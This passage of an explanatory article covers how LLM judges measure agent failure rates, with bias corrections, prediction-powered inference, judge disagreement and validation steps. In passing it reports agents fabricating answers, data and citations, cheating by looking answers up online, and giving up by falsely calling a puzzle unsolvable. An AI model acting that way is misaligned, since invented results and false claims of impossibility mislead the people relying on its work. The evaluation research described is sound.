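| Measure | GAIA, single call | GAIA, separate assessments | SWE-bench, single call | SWE-bench, separate assessments |
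|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged steps that people had also marked | 29% | 82% | 7% | 86% |
| Flagged errors with the right step and category | 15% | 62% | 1% | 64% |
| F1 for categories | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The first row shows a very large improvement in what Madvil and colleagues call "localization accuracy", which by their definition is precision. A judge that flagged one obvious error in each run and missed the other four or five could score 100%. The F1 for categories, which accounts for missed errors, improved much less.

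The single-call method also couldn't process 6% of the GAIA runs and 23% of the coding runs, because they exceeded the model's input limit. A failure rate based on the remaining runs would leave out the longest ones.

One GAIA run shows how step-level and whole-run checks miss different errors. The agent had to find two airflow measurements in a YouTube video, but it made them up. People marked four errors in the run: a poor search, repeated calls to a failing tool, a badly formatted tool call, and the invented answer. The step-level checks missed the poor search and the repeated calls, which were visible only across several steps. The whole-run checks missed the formatting error, but the two kinds of check together found all four.

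Some of the judges' apparent mistakes are due to TRAIL's labels. In one run, the agent made the same malformed tool call several times. The annotators placed the error on the tool's step in two cases and on the model's step in two others. Elsewhere, they labeled the agent's decision to answer without using the search tool as both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", so a count of errors would include that action twice.

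Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement between annotators as high because reviewers changed only 5% to 6% of the steps they checked. But reviewers who start from existing labels may leave a doubtful one alone, and most steps contain no error, so this figure is weaker evidence than agreement between independent annotators would be. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* compared two rounds of human labels for failure modes on the same runs and found agreement of 0.66. Its reference labels include everything marked in either round, which reduces missed failures but keeps the false alarms from both rounds.

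### Correcting a raw rate

If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the failure rate from the flag rate. This requires the judge's recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of runs without the failure that the judge leaves unflagged. In the refund example, it is 540/600, or 90%.

Flags come from two sources: real failures that the judge catches, and sound runs that it flags by mistake.

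flag rate = failure rate × recall + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives

flag rate = failure rate × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the numbers from the refund example, the formula recovers the true rate:

(0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

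*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the 1978 Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The raw rate can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate at which the bias changes direction. It equals the judge's false-alarm rate divided by the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates, which for the refund judge is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 20%. The raw rate is too high below that point because false alarms outnumber missed failures. If only 5% of runs had the failure, the same judge would flag 12.5%, and its precision would fall from 80% to 24%. A judge's precision on one agent is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another that fails more or less often.

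The bias also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a fix halves the failure rate from 40% to 20%. The flag rate falls from 30% to 20%, so the developer sees a reduction of only a third.

### How many labels the correction needs

In practice, the developer has to estimate recall and specificity by having people label some runs. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If θ is the corrected failure rate, f the flag rate, R recall and S specificity, then

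Var(θ) = [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² S(1 − S)/m₀ + θ² R(1 − R)/m₁ ] / (R + S − 1)²

Here n is the number of runs the judge read, m₁ is the number of human-labelled runs with the failure, and m₀ is the number without it. If people label a separate random sample of 200 runs and find the failure in 80 of them, the corrected rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

If the developer ignored the judge and used the failure rate in those 200 labelled runs, the margin would be about 7 points. With a judge this weak, the correction removes the bias but leaves a wider margin than using the labels alone. The correction becomes worthwhile when the judge is much better, or when the labels come from an earlier set of runs with a different failure rate. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the failure rate has changed, provided that the judge's recall and specificity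 haven't.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator of the formula, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags sound runs as often as failed ones. The formula divides any error in the flag rate by J, so an error of 2 percentage points becomes 4 points in the estimated failure rate at J = 0.5 and 20 points at J = 0.1. At J = 0, the formula gives no estimate because it divides by zero.

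J can be close to zero even for a capable model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B.

That difference causes another problem if evaluators measure a judge's recall once and reuse it for every agent. Suppose a second refund agent also confuses items in 40% of its runs but explains its choices more fully, so the judge catches 80% of its failures instead of 60%. The judge will flag 38% of the second agent's runs. Correcting that figure with the first agent's recall gives an estimated failure rate of 56%, so the second agent looks much worse than the first even though both fail equally often.

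In Fiedler's biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations with a weak judge, rates corrected this way could also be further from the truth than the raw rates. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before comparing them.

The formula can return a negative rate if the judge flags a smaller share of runs than its estimated false alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. That study used a model to identify similar pairs of points made by different reviewers of scientific papers. Of 94 pairs that were not similar, the model wrongly called three similar, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%, so if the model flagged 5% of pairs, all of those flags might be false alarms. Estimating the rate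 of a rare failure therefore requires many labelled runs without the failure.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer an alternative that makes no assumptions about the judge. People label a random sample of the runs, and the developer uses the judge's average error on that sample to adjust its rate on the rest:

failure rate = judge's rate on unlabelled runs + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled runs)

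Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 refund runs and find the failure in 84, or 42%, while the judge flagged 62 of the same runs, or 31%. The judge's rate is therefore 11 points too low on these runs. It flagged 238 of the other 800 runs, about 30%, and adding the 11 points gives an estimated failure rate of roughly 41%.

A weak judge can still make the estimate noisier, so a refined version multiplies both of the judge's rates by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

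For the refund judge, the best λ is about 0.46, which gives a margin of error of about 6.0 points, compared with 6.8 for the human labels alone. Adding about 60 human labels would reduce the margin by the same amount. A judge with 95% recall and 98% specificity would reduce it to 3.7 points, which would take about 660 labels without a judge.

The choice between the two methods depends mainly on where the labels come from. Fiedler found prediction-powered inference more stable when the judge was weak, but it generally needs fresh labels for each agent. Lee and colleagues show that it can become biased when the labelled runs differ from the runs of interest, even in cases where the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased. (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses another approach, constrained maximum likelihood, to combine a small set of human labels with many labels from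 a judge.)

### How far a rate depends on the judge

Many published failure rates come from one judge, without correction. In *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) tested how much such rates change with a different judge. They ran four models on 200 questions that require both an image and web searches. A judge decided whether each answer was correct and looked for six kinds of "silent failure", such as citing a page that doesn't support the answer. A run counted as truly correct if its answer was right and it had none of these failures.

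| Model | Runs that gave an answer | Correct answers | Truly correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 136 | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 124 | 61.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 22.9% | 22.3% |

The gap ranges from 0.6 to 7.3 points. It amounts to only 16 runs across all four models, nine of them by Gemini 3.1, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could change it considerably.

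Wu and colleagues had two more judges, one from the main judge's model family and one from another, assess 100 of the runs. The next table shows how closely each agreed with the main judge.

| What the judges assessed | Kappa, same family | Kappa, different family | Raw agreement, different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 0.92 | 0.82 | 98% |
| The agent answered without properly using the image | 0.26 | 0.03 | 25% |
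| It cited a source that doesn't support the claim | 0.62 | 0.26 | 75% |
| It searched repeatedly but answered from memory | 0.57 | 0.30 | 66% |
| It followed text that contradicts the image | 0.51 | 0.47 | 79% |
| It invented a source | 0.32 | 0.32 | 96% |

The judges nearly always agreed about the answer but often disagreed about what had gone wrong. The disagreement was most extreme in the second row, where raw agreement was 25% and kappa was 0.03. This combination is possible only if almost every disagreement went the same way, so one judge must have flagged about 75 more of the 100 runs than the other. The reported rate of this failure could therefore differ by about 75 percentage points depending on the judge.

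One of the study's main conclusions is that stronger models have different silent failures rather than fewer. Gemini 3.1 had the lowest rates of unsupported citations and of following text that contradicts the image, but the highest rate of answering without properly using the image. That rate depends on the label with the least agreement, which weakens the conclusion.

Running the same judge again won't reveal such problems. When Jia and colleagues ran six of their judges five times each, the scores were fairly consistent, with alphas from 0.63 to 0.93, but a judge that consistently applies a label too broadly will overstate the rate every time.

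The method of assigning labels can matter even when the text already describes the problem. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had consultants grade three agents on 70 tasks and explain their grades in writing. Claude Opus 4.5 and a keyword program then each labeled these explanations using eight kinds of failure, such as invented data or a missing section. Jaccard similarity, the number of labels both methods assigned divided by the number either assigned, averaged 0.339. If each method assigns two labels and they share one, the similarity is 1/3, or about 0.33.

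The low overlap limits what we can conclude from the counts, though it doesn't show which method was wrong, because keyword searches miss failures that people describe in unexpected words. Claude Opus 4.6 was labelled as inventing data on 48 tasks, against 17 for OpenAI's o3 and 16 for Gemini, and a moderate number of labelling mistakes might not change that order. The counts for invented citations were 11, 7 and 5, so a few mistakes could easily change which agent looked worst.

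Researchers sometimes accept that individual labels are unreliable but still use the totals. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compared its rule-based failure labels with the majority vote of three language models, and they matched in 77% of the runs where a comparison was possible. The study therefore uses the labels to compare overall error patterns but not to interpret single runs. This is reasonable only if the labeling mistakes are roughly balanced across the kinds of failure.

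### Validating a judge

Dubois and colleagues describe how to validate a judge before using its results:

1. Run the judge on the transcripts.
2. Choose a sample that covers passed and failed runs, cases where the judge was unsure, and every category it can assign. If the judge reports only what it finds, include runs it didn't flag.
3. Have people label the sample, ideally without seeing the judge's answers or knowing what result the researchers expect. One careful person is enough for an objective question, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but subjective questions need several people.
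4. Compare the labels, and repeat the validation if the judge's model changes.

A sample chosen this way has to be weighted before it can give a recall or a failure rate. Suppose people read 100 of 300 flagged refund runs and 100 of 700 unflagged ones, and find 80 failures in the first group and 23 in the second. Scaling each count up to its full group gives an estimated 240 and 161 failures, so the estimated recall is 60% and the estimated failure rate is 40%. The unweighted counts would overstate recall, at 80/103 or 78%.

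For rare behaviours, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first. To find agents that cheat by looking up answers online, for example, researchers could flag every run that used the internet and review those by hand. This saves a lot of reading, but researchers will still miss any cases that the broader scanner doesn't flag.

Their own refusal scanner did extremely well. On 400 samples, it had an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused, and it chose the right one of four refusal categories 99.0% of the time. One researcher labelled the validation set because refusal is "relatively objective". (The paper says that the validated model was GPT-5, but attributes the F1 score to Claude Sonnet 4. By its own advice, a result for one model doesn't validate the other.)

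Even the count of refusals depends on how they are defined. After seeing these results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable. They expanded the category of indirect refusal to include this, which can raise the count even if the agents behave the same way.

F1 also depends on how common the behaviour is in the sample. A scanner with 99% recall and 99% specificity has an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs contain a refusal, but only 0.66 if 1% do, because half of its flags are then false.

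Causes of failure are much harder to validate than refusals. A judge can usually recognise a refusal from what the agent wrote and did, but a transcript alone can't confirm what caused a failure. The students who labelled LongRCA Bench also often chose different steps for the same run, so no judge could score close to 0.998 against all of their labels.
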